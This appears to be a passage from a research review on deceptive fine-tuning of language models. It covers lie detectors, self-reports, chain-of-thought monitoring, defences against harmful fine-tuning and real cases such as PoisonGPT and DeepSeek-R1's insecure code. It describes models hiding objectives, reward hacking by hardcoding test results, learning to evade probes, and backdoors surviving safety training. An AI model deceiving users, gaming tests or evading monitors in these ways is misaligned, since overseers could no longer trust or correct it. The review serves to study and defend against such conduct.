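They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. To check the models' beliefs, they kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For some models, they also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. The Qwen 3.6 models behaved as if they held the belief about gender in 78% of such tests, and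 the Qwen 3.5 models in 60%.

The next table compares how well three detectors catch prompted lies and trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so a detector that flags nothing gets 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
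| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the false positive rate stayed at the intended 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that only about 5% of lies were detected, and 0.65 would mean about 31%. The AUROC of 0.75 for both probes shows that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. But a threshold set on ordinary answers separated the two poorly, and a provider would have trouble finding a better one without examples of the lie.

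Fine-tuning seems to explain only the "Did you lie?" probe's failure. When the researchers produced the same gender-related behaviour with a prompt instead, that probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The other two detectors still performed near chance, so they apparently failed on this kind of lie whether it came from fine-tuning or a prompt.

Lies may be easier to detect in larger and more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors did better on prompted lies as capability increased. Nobody has shown that this holds for trained lies.

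All of this research is circular in one respect, because proving that a model is lying requires showing what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. The tests therefore leave out any lie that leaves no detectable trace, so real detection rates could be lower than the measured ones.

### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach is to train the model to answer truthfully when asked what it is hiding. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct.

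This simple training carried over to a much harder situation. The researchers gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as getting a student to reveal an email address during a tutoring session, and told it to keep the objective secret. They then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having one, which gave an F1 score of 0. After the training, the score was 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

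The method depends on the model's beliefs. In one variation, the researchers used questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, and trained it to call its own answers false and the correct ones true. This matched the facts but contradicted the model's beliefs, and most of the benefit disappeared. Much of it returned when they trained the model to report its beliefs instead. If deceptive fine-tuning had replaced the belief, a model with this training would presumably call its false answer true.

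The trained model also followed the system prompt less often when a user's request conflicted with it (61% of the time, down from 72%). It pursued hidden objectives as before, because the training changed only what it said about them.

### Can self-reports help when an adversary trains last?

Li, Phuong and Tan gave the model its hidden objectives in the prompt, and they warn that trained-in objectives may behave differently. They also didn't test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. A developer that trains a model to report on itself truthfully before release therefore can't assume that this will survive an adversary's fine-tuning, especially since a small amount of training can undo refusals.

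The provider of a fine-tuning API is in a better position because it can train the model after the customer has fine-tuned it. It could copy the finished model, train the copy to report on itself, question the copy and delete it. The customer's model would be unaffected, so side effects on the copy wouldn't matter much.

Anthropic's evaluation is the closest test of this, because the honesty training came after the training to lie. With honesty training, the model with the hidden goal answered honestly in 36% of cases, compared with 10% with prompting alone. A provider would still get a dishonest answer most of the time.

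Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoid training a new copy for every customer. They made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained one LoRA adapter that makes each version describe its own behaviour. For each weight matrix, the model under investigation is then the sum of three parts:

W″ = W + customer's change + introspection adapter

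A provider can add the same adapter to any model tuned from the same original. Some of the training versions gave dangerous reassurances, such as playing down fire risks, much as a chatbot might misstate a product's safety record.

On AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of cases. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues originally reported 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's advantage may be small. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

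The researchers also tested the adapter on nine models that had been covertly fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, using training data in which the attack might be undetectable. In 57.8% of attempts, one of five guesses in a summary of the adapter's reports correctly identified the behaviour. At least one attempt succeeded for seven of the nine models. None of the adapter's training examples resembled these attacks, which is encouraging for a defender who can't predict what an attacker will do.

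False reports are the main weakness. With a version of the adapter, two models that hid their abilities described some form of this behaviour in 33.0% of responses, but AuditBench models that didn't hide their abilities also did so in 15.8%. Cooney and colleagues found that even without an adapter, the original Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of questions, though nobody had trained them into it.

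A self-report is therefore best used as a lead. If the adapter makes a chatbot say that it plays down a product's risks, the auditor knows to check its answers about those risks against an outside source.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can check these steps for signs of deception.

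Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro do this for their 13 trained models. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, much higher than that of the other detectors. But this result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and these are the cases that such a monitor is best able to catch.

Reading the models' reasoning also helped detect deception in the strategic dishonesty study, where models often wrote down their intention to deceive. In Anthropic's evaluation, however, turning on reasoning and showing it to the classifier improved detection only slightly.

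These results suggest that written reasoning reveals deception mainly when the model needs the text to work out what to say. The model has to combine several pieces of information to maintain a secret assumption about the user while denying it, but it needs little reasoning to give a wrong date. In that case, the written reasoning may show no more sign of deception than the answer does.

The reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Yueh-Han et al., 2026) is good news for monitoring, but Cooney and colleagues warn that monitoring could become harder if more capable models gain more of this control.

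A malicious trainer can train a model to write honest-looking reasoning, because the trainer chooses the reasoning in the training examples as well as the answers. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that, because they trained their own models on written reasoning, the reasoning those models write may not faithfully reflect how they reached their answers. If an untrusted party has fine-tuned a model, reasoning that shows no deception is therefore weak evidence of honesty, but reasoning that openly describes a deception is still a very good reason to block the model.

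### What happens when training penalises detected lies

If a probe can detect some lies, a developer might use it during training and penalise the model whenever it raises an alarm. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied this with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The models could cheat by writing the expected test results directly into their code instead of solving the problem. In simplified form, the training tries to maximise

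task reward − λ × probe score − β × D(tuned‖original)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for an alarm. The last term is the KL divergence from earlier, so β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The training had three possible outcomes. A model could remain honest. It could keep producing deceptive text, but with activations that no longer triggered the probe. Or it could change the text so that the probe missed it, typically by adding a justification for the cheating.

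The change in activations happened with or without a penalty, and came from the general drift of the model's internals during reinforcement learning. The penalty encouraged only the change in text. Taufeeque and colleagues show mathematically why to expect this from policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make a sampled text more or less probable according to its total reward, and don't directly push the activations towards a lower probe score.

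When both λ and β were high enough, the training could produce honest models. An earlier study of training on human preferences, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), similarly found that lie detectors reduced deception if they had a high detection rate, if the training kept the model close to its original behaviour, and if it used existing answers instead of ones the model generated during training. A weak detector is risky because it misses many lies, and training can then favour those.

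This mainly helps developers that control their own training. A provider that runs reinforcement fine-tuning for customers could in principle add both penalties, though neither study tested that against a malicious customer. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can leave the penalties out.

Because of the drift, however, a probe that worked on the original model may stop working after fine-tuning, even if nobody tried to evade it. Training a new probe on the tuned model is sensible but not sufficient, since Cooney and colleagues trained separate detectors for each tuned model and still got the poor results above. A developer that trains a model against a probe should also keep a different detector out of the training, because a low score on the first could mean either that the model has become honest or that it has learned to avoid that probe.

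## Can a model be trained to resist deceptive fine-tuning, or be repaired afterwards?

Researchers can make harmful fine-tuning slower and less effective, especially when a provider controls the training run. However, almost all the evidence comes from attacks that try to remove a model's refusals. The main papers on resistant training measure how often a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests, and none of them tests fine-tuning a model to give false answers to ordinary questions. We therefore have to infer from how each method works whether it would stop a chatbot from learning to misstate a product's safety record.

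### Before fine-tuning: rehearsing the attack

A developer can simulate harmful fine-tuning while it is still training the model, and train the model to stay safe afterwards. This takes two sets of examples: refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers to them. If L_safe and L_harm are the model's losses on the two sets, one step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_harm(θ). The gradient ∇L_harm points in the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest, so moving against it makes harmful answers more likely, and η sets the size of the step. The developer then minimises

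L_safe(θ) + λL_safe(θ − η∇L_harm(θ))

The first term trains the model to refuse now, and the second trains it to keep refusing after the simulated step. Suppose two models each refuse a harmful request with probability 0.9, but after one step of harmful fine-tuning the probability is 0.1 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. Ordinary safety training does not distinguish between them, because both have a loss of 0.11. With λ = 1, the combined loss is 2.41 for the first model and 0.33 for the second, so training favours the second.

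*Antibody* adds a term that flattens the slope an attacker's training would follow. It measures how far the harmful loss could fall within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ within ρ of θ

The flatness term is meant to keep the gradient on harmful examples close to zero, so that those examples produce only small updates. In the test, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. With ordinary safety training, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of harmful test requests. Adding only the flatness term reduced this to 13.0%. The model also solved 16.0% of the mathematics problems instead of 10.9%, so the defence didn't make it less useful. However, accuracy was so low even without the defence that it had little room to fall.

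One simulated step is a weak rehearsal for an attack that may last thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore simulates hundreds of steps, with a method called Patcher. It records the total change in the weights, δ, and trains the model to refuse both with and without that change:

αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

Simulating a long attack before every defensive update would be far too expensive, so Patcher reuses the same δ for many updates before computing a new one. The researchers then attacked a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with harmful data from three collections. The simulated attacks had used different examples from one of these. The table shows how often the attacked model answered requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts:

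| Source of the attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

Patcher helped a lot when the real attack resembled the rehearsed one, but hardly at all in the last row. It did somewhat better against the third collection on two other sets of prompts. In the same experiments, none of the three earlier defences tested did better than ordinary safety training against data from the familiar collection, and a defence called TAR did much worse, with 91.2% harmful answers.

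Patcher took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Running the attack and the defence in parallel cut this to 1.55 times but needed 91 gigabytes of memory instead of 35. The tuned models' accuracy at mathematics held up. Refreshing δ five times as often reduced the 18.2% to 8.8%, so a developer with more money could get better protection. Training only on the attacked weights (α = 1) also gave stronger resistance, but it could make the model incoherent.

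### During fine-tuning: choosing what the model learns

A provider that runs the training can intervene in every update. In its second stage, *Antibody* compares the answer in each training example with a stock refusal:

score = log [P(customer's answer) ÷ P(refusal)]

It then turns the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1, and examples with larger weights have more influence on the update. In the simplest version, the weight is proportional to the ratio inside the brackets. Three invented examples show how this would treat a falsehood:

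| Training example | P(answer) | P(refusal) | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a harmless question | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 98.0% |
| False answer to a harmless question | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Harmful answer to a harmful request | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.002% |

The harmful example has almost no influence, because the model is much more likely to refuse. The false answer gets 900 times as much weight, since a question about an inspection doesn't call for a refusal. It still gets much less weight than the correct answer, but this doesn't reliably protect against lies. A true statement about a new product would also be improbable at first and would get the same low weight, and the false answer's weight would grow as training made that answer more probable.

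The weighting works well against harmful examples. Adding it to the flatness term reduced Llama 2's harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%, and rehearsing refusals after a simulated attack reduced them to 1.2%. The complete method reduced harmful answers from 14.5% to 0.6% in Qwen 2 7B and from 32.1% to 0.9% in Gemma 2 9B. It did worst when the customer's task was general instruction-following, where 24.2% of Llama 2's answers were harmful. In that test, the figure was 11.4% with Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples.

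*Surgery* constrains the model's attention instead. An attention head is a component that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Many heads give a surprisingly large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head, the researchers measured this share on harmful answers and on refusals, and took the difference:

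d = share on harmful answers − share on refusals

Harmful fine-tuning increased the number of heads with a positive d, so Surgery adds a penalty only for positive values of d. For example, a head with shares of 0.6 and 0.5 adds to the penalty, while a head with shares of 0.4 and 0.5 does not.

With the penalty, harmful answers fell from 27.6% to 8.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma 2 9B and from 27.3% to 11.3% in Qwen2.5 14B. Mathematics accuracy rose by 3.8 points in Llama and changed by no more than a point in the other two. Training took about a quarter longer. These results are better evidence for the method than for the theory behind it. To show that the heads with positive differences cause harm, the researchers switched them off, but they wrote in one place that this increased harmful answers and in another that it reduced them.

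Both methods rely on telling harmful examples from harmless ones, or harmful answers from refusals. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, consider training data in which single examples contain both useful and harmful material, which guardrail classifiers often fail to block. Their method judges each token separately. It uses two reference models, one with its safety training intact and one that the defender has deliberately trained on toxic data. If the safe model gives a token probability p and the unsafe model gives it probability n, the strength with which the customer's model learns that token works out at roughly

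strength = min(1, 2p ÷ (p + n))

When the reference models agree, the strength is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If p is 0.01 and n is 0.5, the strength is about 0.04, so the model learns very little from that token.

The results vary a great deal. The table shows the best case, the worst case and one in between:

| Model and the customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, with the method | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, with the method |
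|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 42.2% | 1.3% | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 81.2% | 33.3% | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, summaries | 90.0% | 75.4% | 50.5 | 47.9 |

An and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests only in a certain context. Their method reduced the share of harmful requests answered in that context from 85.5% to 26.3% in Llama 2 and from 91.2% to 19.6% in Gemma 3. Outside that context, every version of the models, protected or not, answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests.

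The formula also shows why this defence would probably miss a lie about a product, such as a false claim that it passed its last inspection. Training on toxic data doesn't make a model particularly likely to produce that claim, so both reference models would give it about the same probability, and the customer's model would learn it at full strength. The defender could train the unsafe reference model on falsehoods instead. But the researchers warn that their method becomes unreliable when the reference model wasn't trained on the kind of harm in the customer's data, and a defender can't anticipate every false statement.

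Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the model's activations. The researchers look for directions that represent an unwanted concept, then remove those directions from the activations throughout training. For a direction v of length 1, the activations h become

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Developers can block an unwanted concept during fine-tuning by removing the part of the model's internal activation vector h that lies along the concept's direction v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), for example, the resulting vector h′ is (0, 4). The model then has to learn its task without using the concept. After training, it runs normally, with nothing removed. In models trained on insecure code, including Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, this method reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained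 on.

This result is useful for a customer whose data contains accidental errors. For deliberate deception, the technique could backfire, because the models still learned to write insecure code. A provider that used it on a deceptive chatbot might prevent the broad bad behaviour that would have alerted a tester, while the chatbot kept giving false answers. Nadaf's related experiment blocked shared directions during harmful training and stopped the narrow behaviour too, so the outcome seems to depend on which directions the defender removes.

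### After fine-tuning: repair and the sleeper agents

The easiest repair is to discard the fine-tuning. A provider still has the original model, and anyone who holds a separate adapter can stop using it. Repairing the tuned model is worth attempting only if someone wants to keep the useful part of the customisation, or has the tuned weights but not the original.

Several methods try to separate the two parts. According to *Antibody*'s review of earlier work, Safe LoRA projects the adapter's weights into a subspace considered safe, another method prunes weights it identifies as harmful, and a third blends the tuned model with the safety-trained one. All three look for the changes that weakened safety training. A model that has learned false facts but still refuses harmful requests may have no such changes.

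Renewed safety training needs no analysis of the weights, but it has a poor record against backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours triggered by a particular cue in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of the problem, Hubinger and colleagues used models with backdoors that made them, for example, write code with security flaws. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the model look safer than it was.

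The earlier formula for false answers, with its general tendency a and topic effect b, helps to explain this. When a model trains on a truthful example, the pressure to change is proportional to the probability it currently gives to a false answer. In the earlier example, that probability was about 2% on other topics and 73% on the chosen topic, so a truthful example about the chosen topic has about 40 times the effect of one about anything else. Examples from other topics also have no effect on b. General honesty training can therefore run for a long time without doing much to a lie about a topic it doesn't cover, while a modest number of corrections on that topic may be enough. For someone repairing the model, an audit that finds the topic helps far more than a larger safety dataset.

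Later work suggests that not every backdoor is so durable. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked well against these backdoors but poorly against simpler ones triggered by a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested, and all the models were of modest size. This is mildly encouraging because a deceptive chatbot also responds to the subject of a question instead of a fixed phrase. But these models were trained to produce a hostile outburst, whereas repairing a deceptive model also requires knowing which answers are wrong.

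Another approach, latent adversarial training, was developed partly to remove backdoors. It disturbs the model's activations during repair so that the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. This might bring out a hidden falsehood, but the defender would still have to recognise it as false and supply the truth.

### Why resistance wears off

*A Few Steps Further* reviews 15 defences and argues that they all share the same weakness. The developer of an open-weight model trains it once and publishes it, and the attacker then sees the result and decides how long to train. Some defences protect the model against small changes to its weights, and some against a short simulated attack. Others scramble the internal features that harmful training would use, or tie harmful behaviour to useful behaviour so that learning the first damages the second. After release, nothing maintains these defences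 or counteracts the harmful updates, which all push in the same direction until the weights leave the region that the defence covered.

The mathematics behind Patcher points the same way. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* derives a limit on how far the defender's updates can stray from the ideal ones for a given attack. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit is

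error ≤ η[AT + B(T − S)]

where T is the number of steps in the real attack, S is the number in the simulated one, η is the size of each step, and A and B depend on the shape of the loss. Suppose A and B are both 1 and the developer simulates 300 steps. The bracket is then 300 for an attack of the same length and 5,700 for one ten times as long. Simulating all 3,000 steps would still leave 3,000, because a longer rehearsal shrinks only the second term. The formula is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that the defence fails. It does mean that the theoretical support for the method weakens as the attack gets longer. In practice, too, the benefit of simulating more steps levelled off.

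To test the argument, *A Few Steps Further* applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights and kept training them on harmful examples. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, but the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest would hardly matter. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. In the harshest setting, the defences made practically no difference to Llama 3.1 8B after continued training. The six defended versions finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

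One combination, the VAA method applied to Zephyr 7B, withstood the attacks, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the protected model was much less capable from the start, scoring 42.5% on a set of general tests compared with 66.4% for the unprotected one. The researchers ran each attack once, with one dataset, and acknowledge that a longer attack might have broken this defence too. They did not test Patcher or Antibody.

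Capability matters because some defences are designed to destroy it when someone fine-tunes the model to be harmful. CTRAP, for example, trains the model so that a harmful update will make it output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. The attacker may end up with a harmful model that is useless for anything else. In one test with Zephyr, however, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, which many attackers would accept. This kind of defence is appealing against deceptive chatbots because they have to stay fluent to be believed. But CTRAP is designed to respond to updates towards harmful answers, and training a model to misstate an inspection result might never trigger it.

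### What a provider can do that a publisher of weights can't

The provider of a fine-tuning API can keep a defence running for the whole job, limit the number of steps and repair the model before releasing it, so it doesn't have to rely on protection built in beforehand. *Antibody* combines a preparation stage with a weighting of examples during fine-tuning. Someone who publishes weights can use the preparation stage, but an attacker who trains those weights will leave out the weighting, which accounted for a large part of the improvement. With it, harmful answers stayed below 10% even when the researchers trained for many more passes through the data.

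A provider can also refuse training settings under which its defence is known to fail. When training used much larger updates, 23.3% of answers were harmful under *Surgery*, instead of 8.9%. Mathematics accuracy fell to 6.2%, so honest customers would lose little if the provider banned such settings. Limits on training length should also apply across successive jobs, because a customer who can continue from an already tuned model could otherwise spread a long attack over several short jobs.

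Even a provider that controls the fine-tuning run must be able to tell false examples from true ones. Otherwise, it will apply its safeguards to the wrong part of the data, or to none of it.

### Defences and attacks from different phases

Researchers usually test a defence against the attack it was built for. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues ran five sets of experiments that paired attacks from one phase with defences from another, and the defences generally didn't protect against those attacks. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and whether it had already had safety training.

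A method that reweights training examples does nothing about a backdoor that was in the model before the customer's job began. Hardening a model against harmful examples doesn't protect it if someone later attaches a malicious adapter built in a different way. A provider could combine methods from several phases, but they may interfere with one another, and the survey lists combining defences as an open problem.

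Attacks don't carry over reliably either. In the same tests, attacks that edit a model's weights directly were much less effective on modern open-weight models than they had been on earlier ones. Another study had reported that backdoors learned in one language transferred almost perfectly to others in larger models, but Li and colleagues found no such transfer in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The 2024 experiment that planted false medical facts also changed chosen weights directly, so researchers should repeat it on current models before treating it as a present danger. Similarly, when a defence seems to stop an old attack on a newer model, the model may have been able to resist the attack without it.

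### Has anyone tested these defences on honesty?

The tests of Antibody, Surgery, Patcher and the method by An and colleagues all measure how many harmful answers the model gives and how well it does its customer's task. *A Few Steps Further* comes slightly closer to measuring honesty, because its capability score includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. But the paper averages the TruthfulQA result with those of three other tests, so the average could easily hide a loss of truthfulness. TruthfulQA also wouldn't reveal a lie about one company's product.

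Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception in four kinds of dialogue between two language models. In one, a seller who knows the true features of a house tries to persuade a buyer to come and see it. After each of the seller's messages, another model estimated what the buyer believed, and the researchers compared that estimate with the facts. They call the gap "belief misalignment".

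Suppose the buyer first thinks there is a 50% chance that the house has a garage, and the seller's hints raise this to 90%. The buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9 if there is no garage, but shrinks to 0.1 if there is one. An older measure counted only the size of the change, which is 0.4 in both cases. The new measure can also detect when the seller misleads the buyer without stating anything false, which a check of individual claims would miss. It agreed with human judgements of deception better than the existing measures tested.

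In one study, eight models were deceptive in about 26% of their messages, even with harmless-seeming instructions. Models trained on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with a reward for avoiding deception, and report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Because the comparison is with other models, some of the difference may come from the choice of model rather than the training.

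This shows that training can target deception directly, without relying on refusals. However, Abdulhai and colleagues worked with ordinary models and did not repair a malicious one, and the model that judged deception was given the true facts. Someone repairing a deceptive chatbot would need those facts too, at least for the topic on which it lies. The method also does not protect against someone fine-tuning the model afterwards.

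A developer could try to build that protection by rehearsing deceptive fine-tuning in the same way as harmful fine-tuning, with true and false answers in place of refusals and harmful ones:

L_true(θ) + λL_true(θ − η∇L_false(θ))

The substitution is easy to specify, but it creates a problem that refusals don't. Hardly any honest customer needs a model to start helping with weapons, but many need to change its factual answers as prices, policies and medical guidance change, so a model that resisted every new answer would be a poor product. The developer would also have to train with a limited set of falsehoods, and Patcher's weak result on its third collection suggests that resistance may not extend to unfamiliar ones. Such training therefore seems most promising for well-established public facts that customers rarely have a legitimate reason to change, such as the maximum safe dose of a common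 drug. The developer doesn't have the true answers for a company's own inspection records, so it can't train the model to protect them.

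## Has deceptive fine-tuning been seen outside the laboratory?

None of the best-known cases outside the laboratory is a confirmed example of someone fine-tuning a model to mislead its users. The closest are a 2023 demonstration by a security company and a flaw in a Chinese model that its developer probably didn't intend.

News reports about malicious models often mix up three problems. Many people alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing harmful requests. Some attackers hide ordinary malware in model files. The third problem is models trained to give their users false answers, and figures on the first two are of very little use for estimating how common it is.

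### Models without refusals

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes tests that the Financial Times ran with Alice, an AI safety company, on models altered to remove their refusals. The altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times needed less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3.

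The maker of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both numbers are his own count. The number of users is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, lists over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on tags that advertise the removal of safety features. AI Forensics counted over 2.9 million models of all kinds on the site that month, so about one in 450 carried such a tag.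 Counting tags misses unlabelled altered models and can include copies of the same model.

These figures show how easily modified models spread, but they don't show that the models deceive their users. Someone who downloads a model tagged as uncensored wants the refusals removed, and the tag is accurate. Some of these users have good reasons, such as cybersecurity research.

An altered model can still help its user deceive other people. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, included election disinformation among its test prompts. A model that complies produces falsehoods, but the user asked for them. Training a model to accept harmful requests also has little effect on its answers to neutral questions, as the work on emergent misalignment showed.

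Judging by the download figures, many people run weights that a stranger has altered. A deceptive model could reach users in the same way, and the developer of the original model could not see what it told them, because these models run on the users' own computers.

### Malware in model files

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that researchers found two models containing malicious code. When a developer ran one of them, the code identified the computer's operating system and opened a connection through which an attacker could control the machine. The attack did not depend on the model giving inaccurate answers.

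Counts of infected files may also overstate the number of real attacks. About 20% of the flagged models described in *Some Models Pose Security Risk* opened a connection of this kind, but many of the flagged models apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have uploaded them as tests.

A Hugging Face partner scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. These scans can't detect false answers, because a model's weights are only numbers and a malware scanner can't distinguish those that produce a wrong date from those that produce the right one. A clean result therefore means that the file is probably safe to open, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot tells the truth.

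The fake outage page of 2026 was also a way of delivering ordinary malware, and the attackers behind it altered no model at all.

### PoisonGPT, a demonstration

In 2023, the company Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they altered the model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and to answer other questions as before. The company's account name was EleutherAI's with one letter missing.

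This was deceptive output, because the company intended the falsehood and hid it. According to the AI Incident Database's account of the upload, the model's page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but didn't mention the false answer. However, the company edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model, and did so to make a point about security. The school that unknowingly gives the chatbot to its history students is an imagined example.

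Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks can hardly detect such a change, since the altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because ToxiGen is about hateful language and there is no reason to expect a false fact about the moon landing to affect the score. A test of general knowledge would have been a fairer check, though that would probably have missed a single false fact too.

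Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the removal doesn't show that the platform could have found the model by itself.

The company was also promoting a planned product that would use cryptographic proof to tie a model's weights to particular training data and code. A downloader could then check the publisher's account of how it made the model. This is otherwise very hard, because small random differences between computing runs make it practically impossible to repeat the training and get identical weights. But the proof wouldn't show whether the statements in the training data were true.

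### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which became widely used. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political details in a prompt affected the code that the model wrote, and published the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. They tested 121 versions of each task, including one with no added phrase, and ran each version five times. They used the downloadable weights, so filters in DeepSeek's own app couldn't affect the results. Another language model then rated how secure each program was.

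Without any added phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase, which is about 43% (8.2 ÷ 19), as almost 50%. Each variation had 250 programs, so about 20 more were vulnerable when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

Luck probably inflated the largest of the 121 results somewhat. The broader pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all led to significantly less secure code. The automated rater's mistakes are a smaller concern. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 programs that a person also rated, and if its mistakes were equally common with and without the political terms, they would make the difference look smaller than it was.

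In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. In an earlier example, the model's flawed payment code came with a claim that it followed good practice and provided a secure foundation. For a programmer relying on the code, this is the same kind of false safety assurance that a deceptive fine-tune might produce.

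CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but it thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to sabotage code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may instead have trained the model to avoid or condemn certain groups. The model could have learned negative associations with those groups' names, which could then have lowered the quality of its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment.

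The model's behavior looks more like the effect of political censorship than of planned sabotage. A saboteur would presumably want programs that run and contain an exploitable weakness, but a flawed program in CrowdStrike's published example wasn't valid code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning.

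Unusual details may simply distract the model and make its code worse. The follow-up with the fan club doesn't rule this out, because that prompt was also more ordinary. A better comparison would use equally unusual groups that aren't politically sensitive in China.

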